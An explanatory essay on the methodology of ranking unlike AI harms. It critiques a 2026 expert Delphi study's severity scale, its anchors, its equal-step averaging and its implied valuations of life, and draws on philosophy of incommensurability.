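# Ranking Unlike AI Harms in a Single Expert Risk Assessment

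## What a single ranking of unlike harms requires

Risk ranking means putting hazards in order of importance so that a government, company or research funder can decide which to deal with first. Engineers, insurers and public-health agencies have long done this, often for similar hazards, such as the ways one kind of machine can fail. Artificial intelligence makes the task harder because the harms people attribute to it, or expect from it, have little in common. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks on one scale of severity. They wanted a ranking for the usual reason, that resources are finite and someone has to choose how to use them.

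### Three harms with little in common

One harm often discussed is psychological damage to chatbot users, such as dependence, distress or the worsening of an existing illness. This harm is diffuse, meaning it is small or moderate for each person and spread over many people. Another is job displacement, where AI systems take over people's paid work. The third is an AI-enabled catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with a model's help and that kills millions. This is a tail risk, meaning a small probability of a very large harm.

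| | Psychological damage | Job displacement | AI-enabled catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Some of a very large number of users, a few of them badly | Workers in exposed occupations, and their families | Potentially everyone, including people who never used AI |
| How certain it is | Some harm is close to certain; its extent is in dispute | Some harm is close to certain; its extent and timing are in dispute | It may never happen, and estimates of its probability differ widely |
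| Whether it is reversible | Often, though not after a suicide | Often in part, through new work, sometimes at lower pay | Not for the dead, and not at all after extinction |
| What data exist | Researchers can survey users and follow them over time | Statistical agencies count jobs and wages | There is no past case to count |

The main difficulty with the data on the first two harms is establishing cause. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more than others do, and a firm that dismisses staff after buying an AI system may have had other reasons. Better studies can reduce both uncertainties. The evidence about the catastrophe is only indirect, such as tests of what models can do and the judgment of forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

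### The steps of a ranking

Any ranking of unlike harms takes six steps, and at each step the organisers make a choice that can move a harm up or down.

1. List the risks. The choice is how finely to divide them. "Misuse" as a single entry may come first, while fraud, cyberattacks and weapons as separate entries may each fall below job displacement.
2. Define the outcomes. The organisers decide whose harm counts, over how many years, and what precautions the experts should assume. A short horizon leaves out much of what a slow harm will do.
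3. Elicit judgments. Here the choice is whom to ask and what to ask for: probabilities, scores, or simply an order.
4. Put the outcomes on one scale. Someone has to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, or else write a scale that settles the matter without raising it.
5. Combine the experts. A pooling rule is the formula that turns several experts' probabilities into one. Suppose, as an illustration, that five experts put a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 6.4%.
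6. Sort. The list can run by average harm, by the worst plausible case, or by the chance of passing some threshold.

Steps three and four need the most explanation because they raise the separate questions of what experts can know about a harm and whether any single scale can cover all the harms.

### Why ask experts, and how a Delphi study works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgments, often probabilities, from specialists where data are scarce. It is justified largely by necessity. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the only ways to combine scientific knowledge when policy decisions must be made before the evidence is conclusive. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support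 of decision making*, the paper behind that talk, he also distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from those on which nobody does. Which kind of topic an AI catastrophe is remains an open question. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman point out that highly regarded experts often judge no better than novices, and call for expert estimates to be tested as strictly as data.

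A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps the most senior or most talkative member from swaying the others. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the core of the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and the organisers then send back a summary, typically the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which anyone whose answer lies outside that range must defend it or reconsider. After the last round, the organisers report a statistical summary as the group's view.

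Saeri and colleagues chose the method because data on many AI risks are limited and the field changes quickly. They also expected the rounds to remove disagreements caused only by misread definitions, leaving the real ones.

Early evidence for Delphi was encouraging but limited. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported ten experiments in which 14 groups of students estimated almanac facts, such as Kennedy's popular vote in Texas in 1960, so the experimenters could measure errors against known answers. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. Reconsidering an answer without feedback did not help. In one test, a group without feedback improved on 9 questions out of 20 and got worse on 9, while a group with feedback improved on 8 and got worse on 5. This gain was modest, and the questions were much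 easier than questions about the future of AI.

All of those questions had a right answer. Dalkey noted that the experiments had dealt only with facts, but that organisations were already using Delphi to weigh their objectives against one another, which is a question of value. On a factual question, the median is necessarily at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. This helps on a question of value only if that question also has a correct answer. Dalkey proposed some indirect signs that it might: the answers cluster, they converge after feedback, and two similar groups arrive at similar results. He also mentioned some evidence that people stating purely personal values hardly converge.

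Convergence among experts is only weak evidence that they are right. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that opinions usually converge over the rounds of a Delphi survey. But people may move towards the median either because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

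Ranking AI harms requires both factual and value judgments. Experts must estimate whether an AI-enabled epidemic will kill a million people by 2030, which is a factual question, however hard. They must also decide whether a given risk of that epidemic is worse than ten million cases of mild depression, which is a value judgment. An expert who gives each harm a single severity score combines the two judgments, and readers cannot separate them from the score alone.

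### Probability times severity, and the scale it needs

Scales differ in how much information their numbers give. An ordinal scale gives only order, such as first, second and third place in a race, and not the size of the gaps. On an interval scale, the distances have a defined size but the zero is arbitrary. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses the example of temperature. Boiling water is 180 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as a yardstick, also has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

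The standard rule in risk management ranks each risk by its probability multiplied by its severity:

expected harm = p × s

When a risk has several possible outcomes, the assessor multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds the results. Saeri and colleagues summarise the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to set priorities by this likelihood-weighted impact and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

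Probability cannot be meaningfully multiplied by severity on an ordinal scale, because the scale gives only the order of the levels, not how much worse one is than another. Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, that psychological damage has a 90% chance of reaching level 2 and a catastrophe has a 1% chance of reaching level 5, with no harm otherwise. The products are 1.8 and 0.05, so psychological damage ranks far higher. If each level instead stands for ten times the harm of the one below, the five levels become 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The products are then 9 and 100, and the catastrophe ranks first. The ranking reverses even though the order of the levels and the experts' judgments have not changed.

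An interval scale is enough to rank risks by expected severity if the assessor includes every outcome, "no harm" among them, so that each risk's probabilities add up to one. Changing the scale's unit or zero then replaces every severity s with a × s + b, where a is positive, and every expected value E with a × E + b, so the order stays the same. Multiplying one probability by one severity does not guarantee this. In another invented case, a risk with p = 0.5 and s = 2 scores 1.0, ahead of a risk with p = 0.1 and s = 8, which scores 0.8. Moving the zero so that both severities fall by one point changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.7, which reverses the order. Ranking by this product therefore requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no harm. Spending in proportion to expected harm also requires a ratio scale, because "twice the expected harm" has no meaning without one.

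### Harms without a common unit

Deaths, lost wages and months of depression each have their own unit, but multiplying across all three requires a shared one. Harms are incommensurable when no common unit of measurement captures them. Chang recommends reserving the word for this idea and traces it to Aristotle, who thought some goods were too different for money to measure. One reason philosophers give is that human life has a special status that commodities lack. If they are right, a government has no accurate way to calculate whether the lives a safety rule would save outweigh the price of the equipment. Aristotle suggested that a stipulated currency might still serve for practical purposes. Designers of a severity scale do much the same thing when they place a number of deaths and a sum of money on one level.

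One thing can be better than another without being better by any number of units, and Chang mentions Derek Parfit's idea that some differences can be measured only roughly. Most people would call the death of millions worse than the loss of millions of jobs without needing a unit. But an AI ranking has to compare nearly certain job losses with a small chance of those deaths, and that requires knowing at least roughly how much worse the deaths would be.

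Incomparability is a stronger claim. On the traditional definition, two harms are incomparable when neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" only for incomparability. Any claim of incomparability is also relative to what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one compares the items. Two careers may be comparable for financial security but incomparable for well-being. "Severity" is a rather empty covering consideration, since it may be only a name for a list (deaths, money, rights, mental health) with no indication of how the items combine.

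### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits to Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. In her example, someone is choosing between careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career as it was.
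3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, anything better than the one would have been better than the other. By steps 2 and 3 that is not so, and therefore they were not equally good.

None of the three familiar relations, better, worse and equally good, then holds between the two careers.

The same argument applies to harms. In an example with invented figures, a panel compares mild depression in ten million chatbot users with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, and after long thought finds neither worse. Removing one of the ten million cases would make the first harm slightly less bad. If the two harms had been equally bad, the epidemic risk would now be the worse of the two, but hardly anyone on the panel would conclude that.

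Most philosophers who accept the argument infer that the items are incomparable. Chang objects that this follows only if two things can compare in no way other than better, worse or equally good, and she thinks they can also be on a par. She argues for this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, where again none of the three relations seems to hold. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that one small step in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so working back up the line, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

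### Unknown, vague or on a par

A sceptic can reply that one item in each pair is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that we do not know which. Chang answers with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A drinker may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing. This answer works less well for AI harms because so much about them is unknown, and a panel that cannot decide between job displacement and catastrophe may know too little about both. But the difficulty remained in the invented comparison above, where the facts were fixed.

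A more popular reply is that these cases are vague. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could stay with his mother in occupied France or try to join the Free French in Britain. If his chance of reaching Britain is high, leaving is definitely better, and if it is very low, staying is definitely better. Somewhere in between, neither is definitely better, just as some shades are neither definitely red nor definitely not red. Broome sees no need for any further explanation. He once supported this view with the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now concedes that the principle has counterexamples, though he thinks it may hold in common cases. He relies more on the observation that the case for leaving seems to strengthen gradually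 throughout the middle zone as the odds improve, which vagueness easily explains.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that stipulation settles vague cases but not hard ones. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if somebody decrees that banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open. Zeller, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, denies that stipulation settles vague cases. A borderline case resembles the clear cases on both sides, so there are reasons to classify it either way, and a decree does not remove those reasons. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, instead attacks the line of sculptors. He argues that "comparable with" is itself a vague term, and that we should not trust a chain of small steps that relies on a vague term.

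The dispute is unresolved, and the three diagnoses call for different responses from a risk panel. If the order of two harms is unknown, more research or better forecasters may reveal it. If the order is vague, the panel can get one by defining severity more precisely, as long as it admits that another reasonable definition would have given a different order. If the harms are on a par, neither research nor a more precise definition will put one above the other. In all three cases, anyone who lists the two harms as fourth and fifth is claiming more than the panel found. The panel can instead leave some pairs unordered, which gives what mathematicians call a partial order.

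A fixed order still has an advantage. Chang describes a person who feels free to pick either option in a hard choice. She leaves banking for interior design, then leaves interior design for a banking job without the bonus. Each choice looked permissible, but together they leave her worse off than when she started. A funder who switches between harms that seem neither better nor worse to fund could lose money in the same way. A list that everyone sticks to prevents this, even if its order is partly arbitrary.

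### Ranking artefacts

A ranking artefact is a feature of a ranking that comes from the method and not from the harms ranked. The reversal above, where psychological damage and catastrophe changed places once the five levels had new numbers, is a simple case. Even when no one is careless or biased and every expert answers honestly and correctly, the organisers can produce an order that another equally defensible method would have reversed.

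Saeri and colleagues identify the anchors on their severity scale, the descriptions or thresholds that fix what each level means, as a likely source of artefacts in their study. The top level has several anchors, including more than one million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in". They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. If so, a political risk and a lethal one can get the same score even when one harm is much worse than the other. They add that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below the 10% chance of catastrophe that they use as a reference line.

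An analyst can check whether a ranking is an artefact of the method by holding the experts' beliefs fixed, changing one choice among the six steps, and ranking the harms again. If two harms keep their order under every reasonable alternative, the order probably reflects the harms themselves, or at least what the experts believe about them. But this test cannot reveal an error that every version of the method shares, such as leaving a harm off the list.

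## The MIT expert study: one severity scale for 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. They took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. Some of the 24 are harms that people suffer, such as loss of privacy. Others are conditions that may lead to harm, such as a race between AI developers or a failure of regulation. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, but they all used the same scale.

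### The question

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from each risk between 2025 and 2030. Experts answered by spreading 100 points, which stood for probabilities, over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who expected AI-enabled fraud to do substantial damage, but saw some chance of much worse, could put 80 points on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues preferred this to a single score because a single score hides how unsure an expert is.

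Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a precise figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor experts to a number whose practical meaning nobody knows. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

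To get one number per risk, the researchers scored the five severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 and averaged the scores, weighted by probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5, which has an expected severity of 2.55.

### The main results

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, and intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation. These five risks had the highest mean severity:

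| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Same chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
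| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The five means are within 0.05 points of one another, so their order gives almost no information. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these chances as if the risks were independent, because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Some of the risks also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what the systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones). An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs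 under both.

Experts expected mitigations to lower the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks where it had been high, such as misalignment, where it fell from about 17% to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, at 12% each; and power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment, at 11% each. No risk fell below 5%.

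Environmental harm and unemployment are not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, so a funder who cares about the risk that remains after sensible policy gets a different list. The study's design cannot show why the reductions differ. Experts may think that some risks are easier to reduce or that work on them has already begun, or the higher numbers may have had further to fall.

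### Ten kinds of harm

The experts had a rubric to tell them what each level meant. It lists ten areas of harm and gives an anchor for every level in each area. These are the top three levels, in shortened form:

| Area of harm | Level 3, substantial | Level 4, severe | Level 5, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 to 99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
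| Infrastructure | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | Nationwide internet blackout | Several countries without power |
| Property damage | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |
| Financial loss | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Economic collapse, $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |
| Environment | Long-term damage, endangered species | Collapse of ecosystems, extinct species | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse |
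| Toxic or malicious content | Harassment or incitement that affects thousands | Mass radicalisation and unrest | Civil wars, or people unable to tell what is true |
| Differential treatment | Institutionalised discrimination | Conditions like apartheid | Systemic oppression across the world |
| Human and civil rights | Widespread violations against thousands | Near-total suppression for up to millions | Complete abolition of rights |
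| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to mass surveillance | Total surveillance state |

Level 2 covers serious injuries without deaths and losses of $10,000 to $1 million, and level 1 covers anything smaller.

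When a risk could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied. A disaster that reached level 4 in six areas would score the same as one that reached level 4 in a single area. The rule also gives great influence to the type of harm with the lowest threshold. Level 4 includes both an authoritarian takeover and financial losses starting at $100 million, which a large company can suffer from one failed product. Level 2 includes both election interference and a loss of $10,000.

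The columns originated at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out categories for people who catalogue AI incidents, and left the severity of harm to future work. The rubric also draws on Simon Mylius, who built a tool in which a language model rates reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, writes that he does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". He wanted to measure severity only within each category, which is enough for a tool that gives every incident ten separate ratings. The Delphi study needs harm levels to be equivalent across categories because it gives each risk a single rating.

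Mylius's scale was also meant for single incidents, whereas the experts judged five years of harm across the whole world. The mismatch matters most at the bottom of the scale, where a financial loss is negligible only if it is below $10,000. Hardly any AI risk could cause less than that worldwide in five years. An expert who rated overreliance on AI remarked that a single court case could cost $10,000 if a lawyer filed a brief containing invented material. If the lowest levels are nearly useless, the scores have less room to differ, which may be one reason the leading risks were rated so similarly.

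### What a death is worth on the scale

A level that contains both a number of deaths and a sum of money implies a rough price for a life. The price is clearest where the two bands begin or end:

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | about $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
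| Threshold of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

(The rubric has "casualties" at level 3, but since level 2 already covers severe injuries without loss of life, the word presumably means deaths.)

The implied price of a life is steady at level 3, falls by a factor of 100 within level 4, and then rises tenfold at the threshold of level 5, although the number of deaths there is still one million. It is hard to think of a view about the value of life that would produce this pattern. Nobody intended these prices, but an expert who follows the rubric has to treat $100 billion and a million deaths as equally severe.

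For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million (the "value of a statistical life") in analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths, and a million deaths to $14.2 trillion. A worldwide figure would be lower, since such values rise with income, but even a hundredth of the US figure, $142,000, is more than the value per death implied by the level 5 threshold.

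Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those from forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question that pairs 1,000 deaths with a loss of $200 billion. That comes to $200 million per death, 2,000 times the figure implied by their own threshold. They find that the two sets of estimates agree to within an order of magnitude, but it is hard to know what this agreement means when the dollar amounts per death differ so much.

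The scale equates a death with so little money that the catastrophic level is much easier to reach through financial loss than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm over others, for example because financial loss was easy to quantify. The experts gave one set of probabilities per risk, with no breakdown by type of harm, so the finding about 18 of the 24 risks may largely reflect $100 billion losses. That would weaken an argument in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's public summary of the study, that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The argument is convincing for a million deaths but less so for $100 billion, a sum that several hurricanes have each cost the United States.

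The researchers are unsure where authoritarian lock-in belongs. They also ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, which they list among the difficult judgments that any such comparison involves. Under their rubric, the answer is between 1 and 99 deaths. They suspect that experts could picture the thresholds more easily for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, which would favour security risks.

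### The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion

The threshold for catastrophic financial loss was originally $10 billion. In pilot tests the researchers found this too low, partly because some risks already did more damage than that every year, for which they cite *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). They also note that studies of global catastrophes tend to start at $100 billion or more. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion.

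As a result, a loss of $50 billion has no level. One expert asked in a written comment which category to choose for losses in this range. Experts who rounded up raised the estimated chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues considered adding a sixth level but decided that it would burden the experts more than it would improve the measurement. They could instead have closed the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion, which would also have made the price of a life at the top of level 4 match the price at the next threshold.

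The rubric also does not specify whether the dollar amounts apply to one event, one year or the whole five years. Some experts described the catastrophic level as $20 billion a year. That figure is not in the rubric, but it equals $100 billion spread over five years, so these experts seem to have added up losses across the period. An expert who had a single disaster in mind would have applied a much stricter threshold, because that one event would have to cause the full $100 billion in losses.

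### Equal steps

The ranking by mean severity treats the five levels as an interval scale with equal steps. Take two invented risks. Risk A is certain to reach level 3 and go no further. Its mean severity is 3.0, and it kills at most 99 people. Risk B has a 40% chance of level 5 and otherwise does negligible harm:

mean severity of B = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

If the catastrophe consists of deaths, B's expected death toll is at least 400,000, more than 4,000 times A's, yet B ranks lower. The two risks would tie only if B's chance of catastrophe rose to 50%.

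The rubric's bands are very unequal. For financial loss, levels 2 to 5 begin at $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $100 billion, so each threshold is 100 or 1,000 times the one before. Averaging the levels is therefore close to averaging the number of zeros in the losses. A 50% chance of no loss and a 50% chance of a $100 billion loss average to 3.0, the same score as a certain loss of a few million dollars. If an analyst instead values each level at its lowest amount, the expected loss is $1 million for A and $40 billion for B, and B would rank above A with any chance of catastrophe greater than 0.001%.

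On this scale, moving from minor injuries to a single death adds two points, and so does moving from a single death to a million deaths. Someone could defend equal steps by arguing that severity grows with the order of magnitude of the harm rather than the amount, but few people would accept that these two increases in severity are equal.

The choice also affects the published ranking. Under business as usual, misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm and false information had 12.8%. Yet false information ranks fifth by mean severity, while misalignment is outside the top five. When the severity levels are scored in equal steps, a lot of probability on the middle levels can outweigh a larger chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive version of the results, sorts risks by the share of points on the catastrophic level by default and offers the weighted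 mean as an alternative. Readers can see this ranking artefact by switching between the two views. Two risks, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", rank near the top in both views, which makes their high rank more credible than that of false information.

### Psychological damage

The rubric has no column for psychological harm, although Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that would cover physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. The gap comes from their sources. Hoffmann and Frase name psychological harm as an intangible harm but leave it out of their suggested categories, which they based on what their annotators had found in incident reports. In their work with the AI Incident Database, they prioritized intangible harms that annotators could identify with enough certainty. A harm that is hard to observe was therefore more likely to be left out before anyone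 considered its severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates incidents on a scale with the same origins, now has a separate category for psychological harm.

Because this harm had no column of its own, experts had to account for it in another way. Several comments cite suicide, which counts as physical harm. An expert who rated competitive dynamics gave no points to minor harm because there had already been cases of AI-assisted suicide. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm from loss of human agency, expecting more suicides as more people turn to AI for emotional support.

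Psychological harm that causes no deaths is most likely to register on the scale through financial loss. Hoffmann and Frase note that such harm can lead to medical treatment and so to financial loss. For example, if chatbots caused mild depression in ten million people and each spent $1,000 on treatment, the loss would be $10 billion, at the top of level 4. If none of them could afford treatment and all kept working, there would be no financial loss, and an expert could rate the same depression as negligible.

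The risk closest to this harm is overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI. It ranked 20th by severity but 8th when the experts named their top three concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have weighed something the rubric does not fully capture, or that risks outside a person's own field may have been more vivid.

### Job displacement

The severity scale does have a column for lost wages, but they reach the top of it too quickly. One expert observed that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, and added that this could happen even while society as a whole flourishes. Similarly, if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the $10 million total would count as substantial harm.

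The sum is right, and the total is exactly the threshold for level 5. At that threshold, a year without work for one engineer counts as much as one death. The anchor's wording also conflicts with its number, because level 5 is labelled "economic collapse" but $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Experts who went by the label would have put mass unemployment at level 5 only in extreme cases, while those who went by the number would have put it there almost routinely.

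Job displacement also fits poorly on a scale that began with single incidents. MIT says its tracker does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. The Delphi question partly avoids this problem because it covers five years of harm, but it does not specify what experts should compare those years with. Some workers would change jobs and some firms would close even without AI.

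### An AI-enabled catastrophe

Mass-casualty events have the opposite problem, because the scale stops too early. An epidemic that kills slightly more than a million people and the extinction of humanity are both level 5, though extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many. An expert who came to believe that a catastrophe would kill everyone if it happened had no way to express this. The scores therefore cannot show how much of the concern about dangerous capabilities or misalignment is about extinction.

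The broad top level also makes it hard to compare the results with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that some forecasting tournaments set a far higher bar for catastrophe, at 800 million deaths in one case, and that the tournaments' estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of the gap between those figures and 21% must come from the definition, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing which anchor the panel had in mind.

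### Harm that AI causes and harm that involves AI

Several written comments claim that AI harms have already passed the catastrophic threshold. One states that cyberattacks do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic rating requires, and that the share involving AI is enough by itself. Another makes the same claim about AI-enabled financial scams. The excerpts are anonymous, so one person may have written more than one, though Saeri and colleagues say they chose excerpts to reflect patterns across experts.

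These claims are hard to reconcile with the panel's mean estimate of a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks. If cyberattacks that involve AI already cost more than $100 billion over five years, and if the question was about that total, the estimate should be close to 100%. Most experts may have disagreed about the facts, but it seems at least as likely that they were estimating something else, such as the harm from a single attack or only the damage that AI adds.

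The size of the harm depends heavily on which of these an expert counts. In an invented case, fraud costs the world $500 billion over five years. Criminals use AI in frauds worth $150 billion, of which $110 billion would have happened anyway by older methods. Banks use AI to stop frauds worth $60 billion. The harm involving AI is $150 billion, which is catastrophic. The harm caused by AI is $40 billion, which falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5. The net effect of AI is a saving of $20 billion.

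Hoffmann and Frase address the first part of this problem by counting a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. They count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona who was hit by a self-driving Uber whose model had trouble classifying her, but not the crash of a driverless train in Delhi that hit a wall because staff had failed to set the brakes. The Delphi survey's questions referred to harm "from" a risk and included no such test. Lukosiute and colleagues show what a test might look like for cybercrime by treating the existing damage as a baseline and describing how much AI would have to increase it to add $1 billion or $10 billion.

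Experts noticed the missing baseline. One, commenting on AI that works less well for some groups, gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that can keep patients from getting transplants and may cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. The size of this harm depends on the alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients would not have received. The expert also asked whether one company's gain offsets another's loss from a bad model. After Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results online, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a broader version of the objection, asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only be associated with them because it is now part of nearly everything.

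There is no reason to think this is true of all 24 risks. Harm from misaligned AI, for example, cannot happen without AI. The objection is much stronger for fraud, false information and environmental harm, which were large problems before AI. A single ranking of both kinds of risk may compare the harm AI adds in one with the total harm in the other.

The experts also lacked a rule for assigning harm among the 24 risks. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race between developers leads to the release of an unsafe model that somebody then uses to build a weapon, an expert could count the deaths under three headings. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it directly causes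 other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm, reasoning that other risks better capture its consequences. Both conventions are reasonable, but experts contributing to a single ranking need to use the same one. Competitive dynamics may rank high partly because some experts counted all the harms it leads to.

### AI welfare

One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, if any of them can suffer. The rubric's anchors are all about people, institutions or the environment, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human and civil rights column to AI. This did not work well. One expert saw a more than 99.999% chance that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that in the remaining cases the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. The rubric has no anchor for such an outcome. Another expert interpreted the question as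 partly about people making harmful decisions because they wrongly believe that an AI system can suffer.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their figures, reported its data separately, and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. But the statement that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm includes AI welfare, and it is unclear what the percentage refers to for that risk. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for a similar reason.

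### The case for the scale

The researchers' main defence is that they needed a rubric. Without a shared definition of "severe", each expert would rate the 24 risks using their own, and no one would see where those definitions differed. The researchers used the best rubric they could find. Six experts tried out the full survey while thinking aloud, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds in response. The researchers describe the results as a summary of what experts believe. Burnham reports that Slattery likewise said the team was not predicting that these harms will definitely happen.

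Much of this is fair. A pilot with six people can test whether experts understand a scale, but not whether a million deaths and $100 billion belong on the same level. The answer format is a stronger point in the study's favour. Experts spread their points over five levels and the data are public, so anyone who rejects equal steps between levels can assign other values and rank the risks again. The anchors are harder to fix afterwards. An analyst can decide that catastrophic harm is a thousand times worse than severe harm, but cannot find out whether an expert who put 20 points on the catastrophic level was thinking of deaths, money or the end of democracy.

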